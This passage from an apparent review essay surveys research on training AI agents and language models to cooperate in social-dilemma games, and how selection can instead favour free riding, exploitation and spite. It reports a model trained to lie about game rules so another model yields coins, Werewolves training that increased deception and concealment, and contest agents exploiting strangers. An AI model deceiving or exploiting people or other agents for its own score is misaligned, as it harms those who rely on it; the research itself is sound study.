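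Some of the effect remained after the trained agents were removed. When untrained agents replaced all the trained ones in teams that had settled into cooperation, the cooperation rate fell from 100 to 82.5 per cent in teams that had contained three trained agents, and from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent in teams that had contained one. The new teams could not see the old arguments, but they could see the result of the last round, so they may just have continued a pattern that was working.

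Defection can spread in the same way. The team trained another agent on arguments for defecting and placed it among untrained Llama 3.1 8B agents, whose cooperation fell from 62 to 13 per cent.

### From the Red-Black Game to Sugarscape

Hsing and colleagues also put the trained model into Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents on a grid gather sugar and spice and starve if they run out of either. Half of the agents use up sugar faster and half use up spice faster, so neighbours can often gain by trading. When two agents meet, they talk, agree on an exchange, and then each decide whether to honour it. The researchers ran one population made up entirely of the trained Qwen3-14B and another made up entirely of the untrained version, and gave both the same prompt telling the agents to be exploiters.

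In the trained population, 91.5 per cent of encounters ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6 per cent in the untrained one. Old age, rather than starvation, caused 85 per cent of deaths among the trained agents and 13 per cent among the untrained. The effect was large in a game with very different rules, and it persisted despite contrary instructions.

This result is weaker evidence of concern for others. An agent that cares only about itself also has good reason to trade honestly if it will otherwise starve, and the untrained agents that exploited others were bad at serving their own interests. The researchers point out that the trained agents' "identity leaning", a self-description on a scale from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism), moved towards altruism, but it started at −0.8 and rose by only 0.046, so it remained close to the selfish end.

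Cooperation did not spread easily in Sugarscape either. The researchers mixed trained agents with altruistic prompts ("altruists") into a population of untrained agents with neutral prompts. Two neutral agents traded in 34.8 per cent of their encounters when there were no altruists, and in 34.5, 30.2 and 38.2 per cent when altruists made up 20, 40 and 50 per cent of the population. Only the population that was half altruists showed a clear benefit, and only late in the simulation. In the Red-Black Game one argument reaches the whole team at once, whereas in Sugarscape agents talk in pairs, and many had already become distrustful before they met enough altruists.

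### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b, a small Google model, by reinforcement learning on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They compared several rewards, including the model's own points and a utilitarian reward equal to the sum of both players' points. A deontological reward ignored points and penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

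In the donation game, the utilitarian reward favours helping whether or not the partner helps, and the model trained on it learned to cooperate almost regardless of its partner's behaviour. The deontological reward requires help only after the partner has helped, and favours neither choice after the partner has just refused. The team also rewarded a model for its own points until it played selfishly, then switched it to a moral reward, which undid much of the selfish play. This is encouraging for developers who need to repair a model, but it also confirms that a change of reward can easily alter how a model has learned to play.

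Some of the learned strategies carried over to four other games that, like the prisoner's dilemma, offer two players two actions each. It is less clear what the models had learned, because one that values the players' total payoff and one that always chooses the cooperative-looking action will behave identically until they play a game where cooperating lowers the total. Tennant and colleagues also found that training affected which action label the model chose in prompts that gave no payoffs, so part of what it learned may have been a preference for particular labels. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games are too similar, and the training too long, to establish that the moral principle generalises.

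*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used the "what if everyone did this?" preference from Alger and Weibull's theory to train language models. It computed how a selfish player (κ = 0) and a player with a degree of morality κ = 0.5 would act, and trained one model to imitate each. In a trust game, where one player invests money that grows and the other decides how much to return, the moral model invested 99 per cent on average and returned 88 per cent. But in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer, both models proposed equal splits. A selfish player can have good reason to do this if it expects the other to reject anything less. Both models also sometimes chose actions that did not fit their stated beliefs about the other player.

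### Opponent shaping with language models

Models quickly lose cooperative habits when researchers reward each one only for its own points. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained models from several families against copies of themselves in three games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which researchers renamed the moves A and B so that the models would not recognise the game. Every model's score started above the score for mutual defection and drifted down to it during training.

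In Trust-and-Split, one of the three games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other player. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their demands. They do best over time by telling the truth about their hands and giving all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each an average of 50 points a round. If both always demand all ten coins, each averages 27.5. Models trained to maximize their own points told the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

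The researchers then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment, which counts the other player's gain in favour of an action if that player has treated the model well, and against it if that player has treated the model badly. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split, with the trained model's score first.

| Training | Against its own kind | Against a model trained on its own points |
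|---|---|---|
| Own points only | 27.5 | (the same pairing) |
| Sum of both players' points | 49.9 | 17.5 to 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 to 30.0 |

Training on the summed points gave the best results among cooperators but left the model open to heavy exploitation. Advantage Alignment gave somewhat weaker results among cooperators but protected the model from most exploitation. When the team removed only the alignment term, every run produced a greedy model, so this term was responsible for the cooperation.

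The method failed in two of eight runs, where the model still became greedy. Another model, Olmo 3 7B, began to produce malformed text under the same settings.

The Advantage Alignment models took more than their share when playing against models trained on the summed points, which cooperate unconditionally. They scored 44.9 points, and their opponents scored 37.1. In the Coin Game, Duque and colleagues' much smaller agents had cooperated with an unconditional cooperator. The language models behaved more as one would expect of an agent that helps for the sake of its own score.

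Even a large model can be exploited. The team trained a Qwen model to maximize its own points against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly. The Qwen model learned to claim that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B often complied.

### Passing strategies down as text

Selection can act on language-model agents without touching their networks, because they can inherit written advice. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 copies of one model play a version of the donation game:

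1. Each agent writes a strategy, and starts with 10 units of a resource.
2. For 12 rounds, agents meet in pairs and one of them may give away any amount, which the other receives doubled. No two agents meet twice. The donor sees how generous the recipient was last time, how generous that recipient's partner had been before, and so on up to three steps back.
3. The six agents with the most resources survive. Six new ones read the survivors' strategies and scores, and write their own.
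4. The process repeats for ten generations.

The researchers ran this five times with each of three models, under the same selection. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resources grew greatly over the generations in three of the runs. With GPT-4o, they declined in all five. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and in several runs cooperation rose and then collapsed. Claude's results seem to have depended partly on how much the first generation gave away, which averaged between 50 and 54 per cent in the three successful runs and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one.

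Selection here acts on individual scores in a randomly mixed group, which favours stingy agents unless agents give more to those who have been generous. Claude's later strategies did this. For example, one started by giving 62 per cent, then based each gift on the last three donations in the chain and gave less to anyone who had donated under 24 per cent. The surviving agents were more generous than the others in six generations of Claude's best run, compared with two generations of GPT-4o's best run.

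However, selection may not fully explain the rise in generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, generosity could rise over generations with little effect from selection. Vallinder and Hughes suggest separating the two effects by testing new agents' strategies against a fixed population.

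In another version of the game, donors could give up some of their resources to destroy twice as much of a recipient's. Claude agents did this in only 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up with more resources than without this option. Gemini agents did it in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up with far fewer. The prompt told all agents to maximise their own resources, so these experiments did not test whether they cared about the recipients.

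### When models reason before they choose

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and several studies suggest that this can reduce cooperation. The clearest early evidence comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), in which GPT-4o played a single round of a public goods game with three other players. Each player chose whether to put their money into a common pot, which was doubled and divided equally among all four. A player gets back only half of their own contribution, but all four double their money if everyone contributes. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent when it first reasoned through 15 steps.

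This comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning steps because it uses the same model in both conditions. But GPT-4o also wrote the steps, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The steps may therefore have given the model a selfish goal as well as an opportunity to reason before answering.

Li and Shirado then compared models from four developers with their reasoning counterparts. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated, and what share of its money it gave away in a dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say.

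| Model, then its reasoning counterpart | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 41%, 32% |

The size of the drop in cooperation depends heavily on the developer. Claude kept cooperating in nearly every trial, so reasoning alone doesn't make a model defect. The dictator game is the best test of motive here because the recipient can never repay or punish, so a purely self-interested player would give nothing. The reasoning models gave less than the others, but more than a quarter. However, no real money was at stake, and the models have probably read many descriptions of people sharing in this game.

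Groups of four language models played the public goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. A training process that copied the highest scorer from each mixed group would therefore copy o1, even though all-GPT-4o groups scored about five times as much as all-o1 groups.

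*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 based their choices mainly on how their partner played. They cooperated about one and a half times as much with partners with good reputations as with partners with bad ones, but the partner's emotional expressions made no overall difference. Conditional cooperation like this serves a player's own interest in a repeated game better than always defecting. The models differed from each other in the last round, when a self-interested player would stop cooperating.

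*The Memory Curse* (2026) found that cooperation tends to erode as models see more of the game's history. When models reasoned explicitly, this was usually because they retaliated for past defections. Without explicit reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B contributed to a public good in at least 99.5 per cent of decisions, whether it saw no past rounds or 80. But in some other games, cooperation was unreliable without reasoning, collapsing in some runs but not in others.

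Strategic thinking sometimes leads models to withhold help even when helping would put them at no disadvantage. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other at no loss to themselves, so sharing everything was the best policy. Some models still held information back as leverage or offered it only in trade. They seem to have wrongly treated the situation as a market. The wording of a problem can also make models less cooperative. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested leading models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. They reached the best outcome for everyone 61 per cent of the time, and presenting a scenario in formal game-theoretic terms made their choices more selfish.

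Reasoning can also lead to cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar the other player was to them in a prisoner's dilemma. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, cooperated more as similarity rose, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. Self-interest could explain this pattern, although it resembles favouritism towards kin. A player that expects its partner to reason exactly as it does can conclude that they will either both cooperate or both defect, and that mutual cooperation is better for itself. The models followed the researchers' formal account of this reasoning more closely when they reasoned harder, which suggests that they cooperated more from calculation than from fellow feeling.

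### The button poll

An informal observation behind Agarwal's essay for Softmax provides related but much weaker evidence. In 2026, an online poll asked people to imagine that everyone must press a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. People put the question to AI models, and Agarwal noticed that models that answered quickly often chose blue, while those that reasoned explicitly or had trained heavily on formal problems more often chose red.

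Agarwal cautions that these answers can't be interpreted conclusively, because models can take on different personas and small changes in wording change their choices. He adds that a quick answer may still involve reasoning inside the network, so it isn't necessarily a reflex.

The poll also differs from a social dilemma such as the donation game, in which everyone loses out if nobody helps. If everyone presses red in the poll, everyone lives. As Agarwal points out, a person who cares a great deal about others could press red because they expect most people to do the same, in which case pressing blue would only add a death. A shift from blue to red therefore shows a change in how models expect others to behave or in how they approach the question, but not necessarily that they care less.

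### Effects outside the games

People who would train AI systems in games hope that the effects will carry over to ordinary work. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small part of this idea in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3 models on games such as Werewolves, in which a majority tries to identify hidden opponents posing as members of the group. They first trained the models to imitate winning players, then used reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on whether the model won or lost.

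The 4-billion-parameter model won 33 per cent of its games against a stronger opponent before training, 57 per cent after imitation and 81 per cent after reinforcement learning. In three similar games that it had not trained on, the figures were 39, 40 and 54 per cent, so only the reinforcement learning improved its results in those games. This gain was fragile, since when the team repeated the training, the model reached 51 per cent on the new games and then fell back to 38.

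The trained models shared information more openly with their teammates and checked claims against public evidence. But they also played the hidden side, where winning requires deception, and their win rate on that side rose from 46 to 74 per cent against the opponent they had trained with. He and colleagues tested the models' honesty outside the game with AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to keep bad news from a user. The trained models told fewer outright falsehoods but more often concealed information or were evasive, so a user who needed the information might be no better off.

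In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model for good conduct directly rather than through games. They devoted 5 per cent of its reinforcement learning to realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared it with a model that received the same amount of computation, all of it spent on ordinary training. The model with the special training did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking and health advice, among other things. It did significantly better on 30 of them and significantly worse on three. When the team limited the special training to conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

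None of the game-training studies above tested anything like this range. Hsing and colleagues checked only that their trained model had not become worse at mathematics and programming. Developers who want an assistant that treats its users well currently have much better evidence for rewarding that conduct directly than for expecting it to emerge from games.

### Whether anyone measured motive

Unlike the small game-playing agents, language models can explain their choices, and researchers have begun to analyse these explanations on a large scale. *CoopEval* (2026) uses a judge model to check each agent's reasoning for 15 possible justifications, across more than 8,500 decisions per model. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* examined 8,807 private thoughts and found that models which withheld help usually did so deliberately. The paper acknowledges that a model's stated reasons may rationalise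 a choice rather than determine it.

Training can make an agent's explanations of its behavior useless as evidence of its motives. Hsing and colleagues kept only training examples in which the teacher appealed to the common good, so the agent trained on them would give altruistic reasons whether or not it valued anyone's welfare. The self-descriptions of their Sugarscape agents have the same weakness.

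Behaviour would be better evidence, but none of these studies compared a model before and after game training to see whether it became more willing to help a partner who could never repay it. Dictator games would be an easy first test. Li and Shirado's results already provide a baseline for several models, and any increase in giving after game training would be hard to explain as a strategy for earning more points, unless the model suspected that its generosity was being graded.

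## How the selection process breaks down

The experiments that produced cooperative agents depended on a loop that scored agents, copied the better ones and gave them partners to learn with. Each stage can go wrong even if the designer chooses sensible games.

### Measures of cooperativeness

The rough measures that Wang and colleagues used to match cooperative agents could reward something other than cooperation. In Harvest, a below-average score counted as cooperative, even if the agent was merely bad at finding apples.

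Being attacked has the same effect. Suppose all five players collect 100 apples and one of them tags another once. The victim ends with 50 points, the attacker with 99 and the other three with 100, so the average is 89.8. The victim ranks as the most cooperative player although it took as many apples as anyone else, and the attacker ranks second.

In Cleanup, the team counted cleaning steps, so an agent that kept cleaning where there was no waste could have ranked as highly as one that removed waste.

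Groups matched by these measures still got very high returns, possibly because faking cooperation reduced an agent's chance of being copied. Selection copied agents according to their own scores, and a Harvest agent had to score below its group's average to get cooperative partners next time. An agent that learned how the matching worked could alternate, scoring low in one game and exploiting its generous partners in the next. Wang and colleagues did not report checking for this strategy.

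A designer can reward the result of an action instead of the action itself. One team tried this in the 2023 Melting Pot contest, where agents had to play alongside strangers. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the team tracked which agents had cleaned in the last ten steps and rewarded them whenever anyone ate an apple. It wanted agents to learn where cleaning helped, not just to repeat it. But an agent could still get credit for apples that grew because of another agent's cleaning, and the method requires the designer to know in advance how helping leads to a benefit.

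### Forged signals

If agents choose their own partners, they need some sign of who will cooperate. In the greenbeard thought experiment, the sign is a beard. But a mutant can keep the beard and stop helping. Such mutants receive as much help as real helpers but give none, so they spread. Once everyone has the beard, it no longer shows who will cooperate, and selection favours defectors as it does when partners are matched at random.

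Wang and colleagues avoided forgery by measuring behaviour themselves, and they acknowledge that agents in such games cannot normally observe honest signals of cooperativeness.

Several contest teams programmed their agents to recognise teammates by secret signals. In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls and can eliminate one another. The winning team's agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the beam that claims walls. If a neighbour did not perform the same sequence, they treated it as a stranger. When two of the team's agents met later, each fired the beam once as a greeting. An agent that fired more than eight times had to be a stranger, since there were only eight other players to greet.

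These signals worked because the strangers had finished training beforehand and could not learn them. A stranger that copied the greeting would have passed as a friend. Another team planned for its agents to identify themselves by turning blue, an unpopular colour in a game about planting berries. The team discovered on the last day of the competition that it had confused the codes for red and blue, and it did poorly in that game.

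Wang and colleagues' shared reward network makes signals unnecessary because all five players in a game have the same intrinsic reward. The method requires a group score to select the reward network and a central process that can set every player's reward.

### Group scores and idle agents

A group score does not show who contributed. Du and colleagues describe the "lazy agent" problem, in which some members of a team become complacent because they share in the reward whatever they do. If the selection process copies agents based on their team's score, it can copy the idle ones too.

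Suppose each working agent adds 10 points to its team's score and an idle agent adds nothing. An idle agent with four working teammates gets a fitness of 40, while a working agent with four idle teammates gets 10. Copying after a single game would favour the idle agent.

If teams are redrawn at random, averaging each agent's score over many games separates its contribution from its teammates'. When half the population is idle, chance differences in teammates typically move a team's score by about 10 points, as much as the agent's own contribution. After 100 games, they move the agent's average by only about 1 point, so its 10-point contribution is clear. Larger teams need more games. If teams never change, averaging doesn't help, because teammates always get the same score.

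Ordinary learning has a similar difficulty, and researchers have developed more precise remedies for it. One method, called COMA, trains a critic network to estimate the team's future reward from the actions of all the agents. To judge one agent's action, COMA compares the estimate for that action with the average estimate for all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by how often it takes each, with everyone else's actions held fixed. Suppose the critic estimates 40 points if the agent cleans and 30 if it wanders, and the agent does each half the time. The average is 35, so cleaning gets a credit of +5 and wandering gets −5, however well the teammates did.

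Another method, VDN, learns a separate value for each agent and requires these values to add up to the team's value. This works badly when agents' contributions depend on each other. In the Escape Room game, for example, three agents must pull a lever together, so one agent's pull is worth nothing unless two others also pull. A later method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a neural network and requires only that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's.

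All three methods need a central trainer that can combine information from every agent, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible among AI systems with different owners. Du and colleagues also warn that the critic's figures are estimates and that the approach may not work for very large problems.

### Free riders among unconditional helpers

Copying can destroy cooperation even when individual scores are accurate. Suppose 49 agents always help in the donation game and a mutation turns the fiftieth into a defector. At each copying step, every agent compares its average score with that of one randomly chosen agent and copies that agent if it scored higher. Defectors always score higher than helpers, so a helper that picks a defector becomes one. If a share h of the population helps before a step, about h² helps after it.

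| Copying steps | Share of helpers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.84 |
| 4 | 72% | 1.45 |
| 6 | 27% | 0.55 |
| 8 | under 1% | 0.01 |

Every copy was of an agent that scored higher at the time, yet the average score fell almost to zero.

The closest measured case is Wang and colleagues' experiment with individual reward networks, which tended to evolve selfishly under random matching. The experiment did not begin with a population of helpers, so it shows selection failing to build cooperation, rather than destroying cooperation that already existed.

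Agents that stop helping defectors are harder to exploit. An agent playing tit-for-tat loses only 1 point to each new defector, however long the game lasts. But it has to recognise its partners and remember what they did. One mistaken refusal can also start a long series of retaliations between two agents that would otherwise cooperate.

### Quick gains and lucky scores

Population-based training also has weaknesses unrelated to social dilemmas. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* presented the method as a way to discover a schedule of settings that changes during training, instead of one fixed choice. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* shows how the method favours immediate gains, using an example from image recognition, where reducing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to a network) usually improves accuracy at once. A good schedule keeps the rate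 high for much of training, but the population reduced it early because agents with lower rates scored better straight away. The resulting schedule reached 71.7 per cent accuracy on a standard test, compared with 76.6 per cent for a hand-made one.

The paper's remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. In one group, networks compete on present performance, as usual. In the others, they compete on how quickly they improve with further training, which extra workers called evaluators carry out. The method reached 76.5 per cent. It takes a lot of computation, though. Under the paper's rules, 18 of the workers in a 50-worker run are evaluators, which leaves 32 for the population. The method also relies on the assumption that, of two similar networks, the one improving faster will end up better. A lone helper among defectors would fail this test, because its score improves only if the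 others start to help.

Scores are also noisy. Suppose a helper and a defector each play one donation game with a random partner, and half of all partners help. One time in four, the helper receives help and the defector does not, so the helper scores 2 and the defector 0. Over ten games, the helper still comes out ahead about 6 per cent of the time. This noise slows selection against helpers, and it also slows their spread when the matching favours them.

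Copying a lucky agent is sometimes useful. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes replacing unlucky agents with luckier ones as an advantage of the method, since chance events in training leave some networks better than others. But if an agent scored well only because it met generous partners, copying it brings no benefit.

Designers can set stricter conditions for copying. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent copied another only if the other's performance was significantly better. Wang and colleagues' moving average also limited the effect of lucky games, but it adjusts slowly. With their settings, if an agent suddenly changed its behaviour, its fitness would take nearly 700 games to move halfway to the new level. Selection based on such an average would be slow to respond to a new free rider or a useful new helper.

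### Loss of diversity

Each copy replaces one network with another, so the number of separate lineages can fall but never rise. If every agent in a large population compares itself with one random agent and copies that agent's network when the other agent scored higher, about 37 per cent of the original networks disappear in the first step, assuming no two scores are equal. Mutation does not restore them, because the standard method changes an agent's settings but not the copied network. The copies can diverge only through further learning.

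Variants of population-based training are often designed for efficiency rather than diversity among agents. According to *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, PB2 chooses settings by a method that offers guarantees even with small populations, and SEARL lets all agents learn from a shared store of experience. Neither feature is likely to keep agents different from one another.

A designer can divide the population into groups that rarely exchange networks, though good discoveries then spread more slowly. One contest team created variety directly by randomly assigning each agent a "persona" at the start of each game. When the population's average reward was higher, agents with a prosocial persona earned more and agents with an antisocial persona earned less. This gives agents a wider range of partners, but it also deliberately trains some of them to harm the group.

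### Private conventions

Agents that train only with near-copies of themselves can develop habits that other agents don't share. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained together can settle on any of the nine and always get 1 point. But if each pair chose its lever at random, two agents from different pairs match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points.

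Other-Play trains an agent with a partner that may have randomly relabelled the equivalent parts of the game. In one example, two players score only if they choose the same lever; nine levers are worth 1 point each and one is worth 0.9. The agent can't rely on "the third lever", because any of the nine equivalent levers might be third for its partner. The 0.9-point lever is the only one both players can always identify, so both learn to choose it, giving up a tenth of a point to coordinate reliably with strangers. However, the designer has to know which parts of the game are interchangeable, and the method assumes that the stranger has reasoned in a similar way, so it is harder to coordinate with an agent that has different habits or interests.

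Du and colleagues describe another approach, in which an agent learns to deal with several types of partner. When it meets a stranger, it works out from the stranger's actions which type the stranger resembles and chooses its behaviour accordingly. This works only if training has included a wide enough range of types.

### The Melting Pot contest

DeepMind researchers released Melting Pot in 2021 to measure how well agents play with unfamiliar agents. Developers train a group of agents in a game, then test them in the same game with agents they have not met. In some tests most players are the developers' own agents, and in others most are unfamiliar ones, so the trained group's habits may not prevail.

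*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that more than 100 teams entered. The competition used four games: a seven-player Cleanup, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, a berry-planting game and Territory: Rooms. In the final stage, agents from 23 teams played in 51 tests they had not seen before, and eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. The winner used hand-written rules for each game instead of trained agents.

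Teams received points only for the average score of their own agents, and many high-scoring teams left the strangers badly off. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team worked together to kill the only stranger and then shared its territory. In another, a team's agents met strangers that would clean the river if they saw someone else clean it. The agents cleaned until the strangers started, then switched to eating apples.

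The organisers had expected trained agents not to exploit the difference between teammates and strangers, but had not allowed for handwritten rules, which exploited it more severely. The top two teams also did very well in a few games and badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues suggest ranking teams on each game separately and measuring the strangers' scores too. Counting those scores would penalise killing strangers, but might reward an agent for feeding free riders, so the designer would have to decide how much weight to give them.

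The contest also showed how hard it is to train agents to play with strangers. One team found that self-play was usually unstable and generalised poorly. Adding unfamiliar, ready-made agents from the practice tests slowed training without helping significantly, partly because of technical problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, the team thought the best strategy was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against all others. It couldn't tell the two groups apart from the images on screen, so it trained its agents always to cooperate, which earned more than always defecting.

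### What the high scorers could do

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the top entries had won through social skill. The organisers had labelled each test with the abilities it called for, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels and estimated the probability, θ, that an entry had each ability. They also estimated a base chance, ρ, of doing well when an ability was not needed.

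The model predicts an entry's score in a test, on a scale from 0 to 1, by multiplying seven numbers, one for each ability. If the test requires the ability, the number is θ, the probability that the entry has it. Otherwise, the number is ρ. With ρ = 0.95, the predicted score is about 0.70 in a test that requires none of the seven abilities. If the test requires one ability and the entry has it with probability 0.5, the predicted score falls to about 0.37.

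High-scoring entries had a clearly higher base chance, so they did best where cooperation was not needed. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. The entries did not differ much in forgiveness or teaching. In their own analysis, Trivedi and colleagues similarly found that the winning team was good at adapting to groups of strangers and defending itself, but among the worst in the prisoner's dilemma.

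The base chance enters the prediction for every test that does not require all seven abilities, so it partly reflects the overall score. The finding that several social abilities did not rise with it is more informative, but still tentative. Some labels applied to only a few tests and others always appeared together, so the analysis could not, for example, separate teaching from punishing. Tešić and colleagues also kept only labels associated with lower scores, and reported abilities only for entries whose results their model predicted reasonably well.

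A successor competition, the Concordia Contest, applies the same idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) focuses on whether agents keep cooperating in new social situations, especially with unfamiliar partners.

### Learning while everyone else learns

An agent judges its actions by their past results, but its partners are learning too, so those results may no longer hold. An agent that found helping worthwhile among cooperators may keep helping after they start defecting. Another may give up on helping just as its partners begin to cooperate. A trainer could try to learn the value of every combination of actions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. With eight actions each, five agents have 32,768 combinations at every step, and ten have more than a billion.

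A central critic like COMA's reduces the problem because it takes everyone's actions into account. The slow evolution in Wang and colleagues' experiment also gave agents time to adapt to one intrinsic reward before selection changed it, but this means each generation takes a lot of computation. Some researchers see a benefit in the constant change. Du and colleagues note that a growing population can push agents to explore strategies they would not otherwise try. Ngo's hope that agents will make their shared world steadily harder for one another relies on a similar effect.

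The population may also go round in circles. Suppose agents play repeated donation games that last ten rounds on average, with b = 3 and c = 1:

1. Everyone plays tit-for-tat. Each pair cooperates and each player gets 20 points.
2. Agents that always help also get 20 points here, so selection does not remove them, and their share can grow by chance.
3. A defector gets 30 points from an agent that always helps and 3 from a tit-for-tat player. Once unconditional helpers exceed about 63 per cent of the population, a defector averages more than 20 points and defection spreads.
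4. When nearly everyone defects, tit-for-tat players lose only 1 point to each defector and get 20 from each other. In a population of 50, four of them are enough to outscore the defectors, and the cycle can start again.

A developer who stopped training at step 2 would see full cooperation in a population that was close to collapse. In several of Vallinder and Hughes's runs, cooperation among Gemini agents rose and then collapsed. This might be part of such a cycle, but ten generations are too few to tell.

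Agents can forget how to deal with a threat once it has disappeared. One contest team trained its agents to plant red berries and attack any agent that planted another colour. After some time in self-play, no agent planted other colours, and the agents forgot the value of attacking. The team restored the threat by filling 8 of the 16 places, and later 12, with agents that acted at random.

A more general remedy is to keep older versions of the agents as training partners, so that no strategy disappears completely. This takes storage and many extra games, and the agents spend much of their training with partners that no longer represent the population. The method also protects agents only against strategies that have already appeared.

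## What competition can select instead, and whether concern extends to humans

A selection process can favour harmful agents even when it scores agents accurately and gives them varied partners. It copies the agents that rank highest, and an agent can rise by lowering its rivals' scores as well as by raising its own. Competition between groups can favour agents that are loyal to their own group and hostile to everyone else. Even if training produces concern for others, that concern may not extend to humans, who take little or no part in the games.

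### When harming a rival pays

Suppose an agent can give up c points to take h points from one rival, and the trainer compares its score with the average score of its n − 1 rivals. The attack lowers the agent's own score by c and the rivals' average by h/(n − 1). The agent's relative position therefore changes by

h/(n − 1) − c.

Harming a rival benefits the attacker when the rival loses more than n − 1 times as many points as the attacker does. The attacker loses points but rises in rank, and biologists call such behaviour spite.

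In Cleanup, for example, a tag takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target. If the trainer compares an agent's score with the average of the other four players in its game, one tag improves the agent's relative score by 50/4 − 1 = 11.5 points. If the trainer compares it with the average of the other 49 members of a population of fifty, the gain is 50/49 − 1, or about 0.02 points. With more than 51 agents, tagging lowers the tagger's relative score. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold, since r is −1/49 for randomly matched agents in a population of fifty and the "benefit" to the target is −50.

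This is only arithmetic about the copying step, not a finding of Wang and colleagues. Their agents tagged each other much less in Cleanup than in Harvest, although the tag was the same in both games. Within a game, an agent learns from its own reward, and it loses a point for each tag without gaining any apples. Learning therefore discourages tagging unless the target's response benefits the tagger.

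A large population offers less protection if the trainer copies only the top scorer. Suppose one agent has 100 points, another has 99 and all the others have fewer than 90. The second agent can tag the leader and win with 98 points, however many rivals it has.

A trainer can remove the incentive to harm rivals by copying every agent that reaches a fixed score, because harming a rival then doesn't help an agent reach it. But population-based training usually has a fixed number of places, so the trainer has to rank agents. The next best option is to compare scores across a large population.

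### Spiteful preferences

An agent that harms its rivals to win a ranking may have no wish to harm them, just as an agent that helps may have no wish to help. Spite as a preference is the opposite of prosocial motivation. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) puts both on a single scale, λ. At 1 an agent values others' welfare as much as its own, at 0 it ignores their welfare, and at −1 it values harming them as much as benefiting itself. A tag changes such an agent's reward by −1 − 50λ, so even slight spite, any λ below −0.02, would make tagging attractive.

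The prisoner's dilemma would not reveal such a preference, since Albarracin and colleagues' spiteful and selfish agents both defected nearly every time.

The Center on Long-Term Risk works on preventing catastrophic conflict involving AI. Its paper *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, considers how training might produce spite. It defines a spiteful agent as one intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. The definition includes a general wish to harm, vengefulness, and spite towards a particular group. Macé and colleagues worry that a spiteful agent would see a destructive conflict as less bad, because it values the other side's losses, and would find winning more rewarding.

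They suggest several ways spite could arise. The most direct is ranking agents against each other, since wanting to harm rivals then helps an agent score well. An agent might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when it does them no good, or by applying a useful lesson too broadly.

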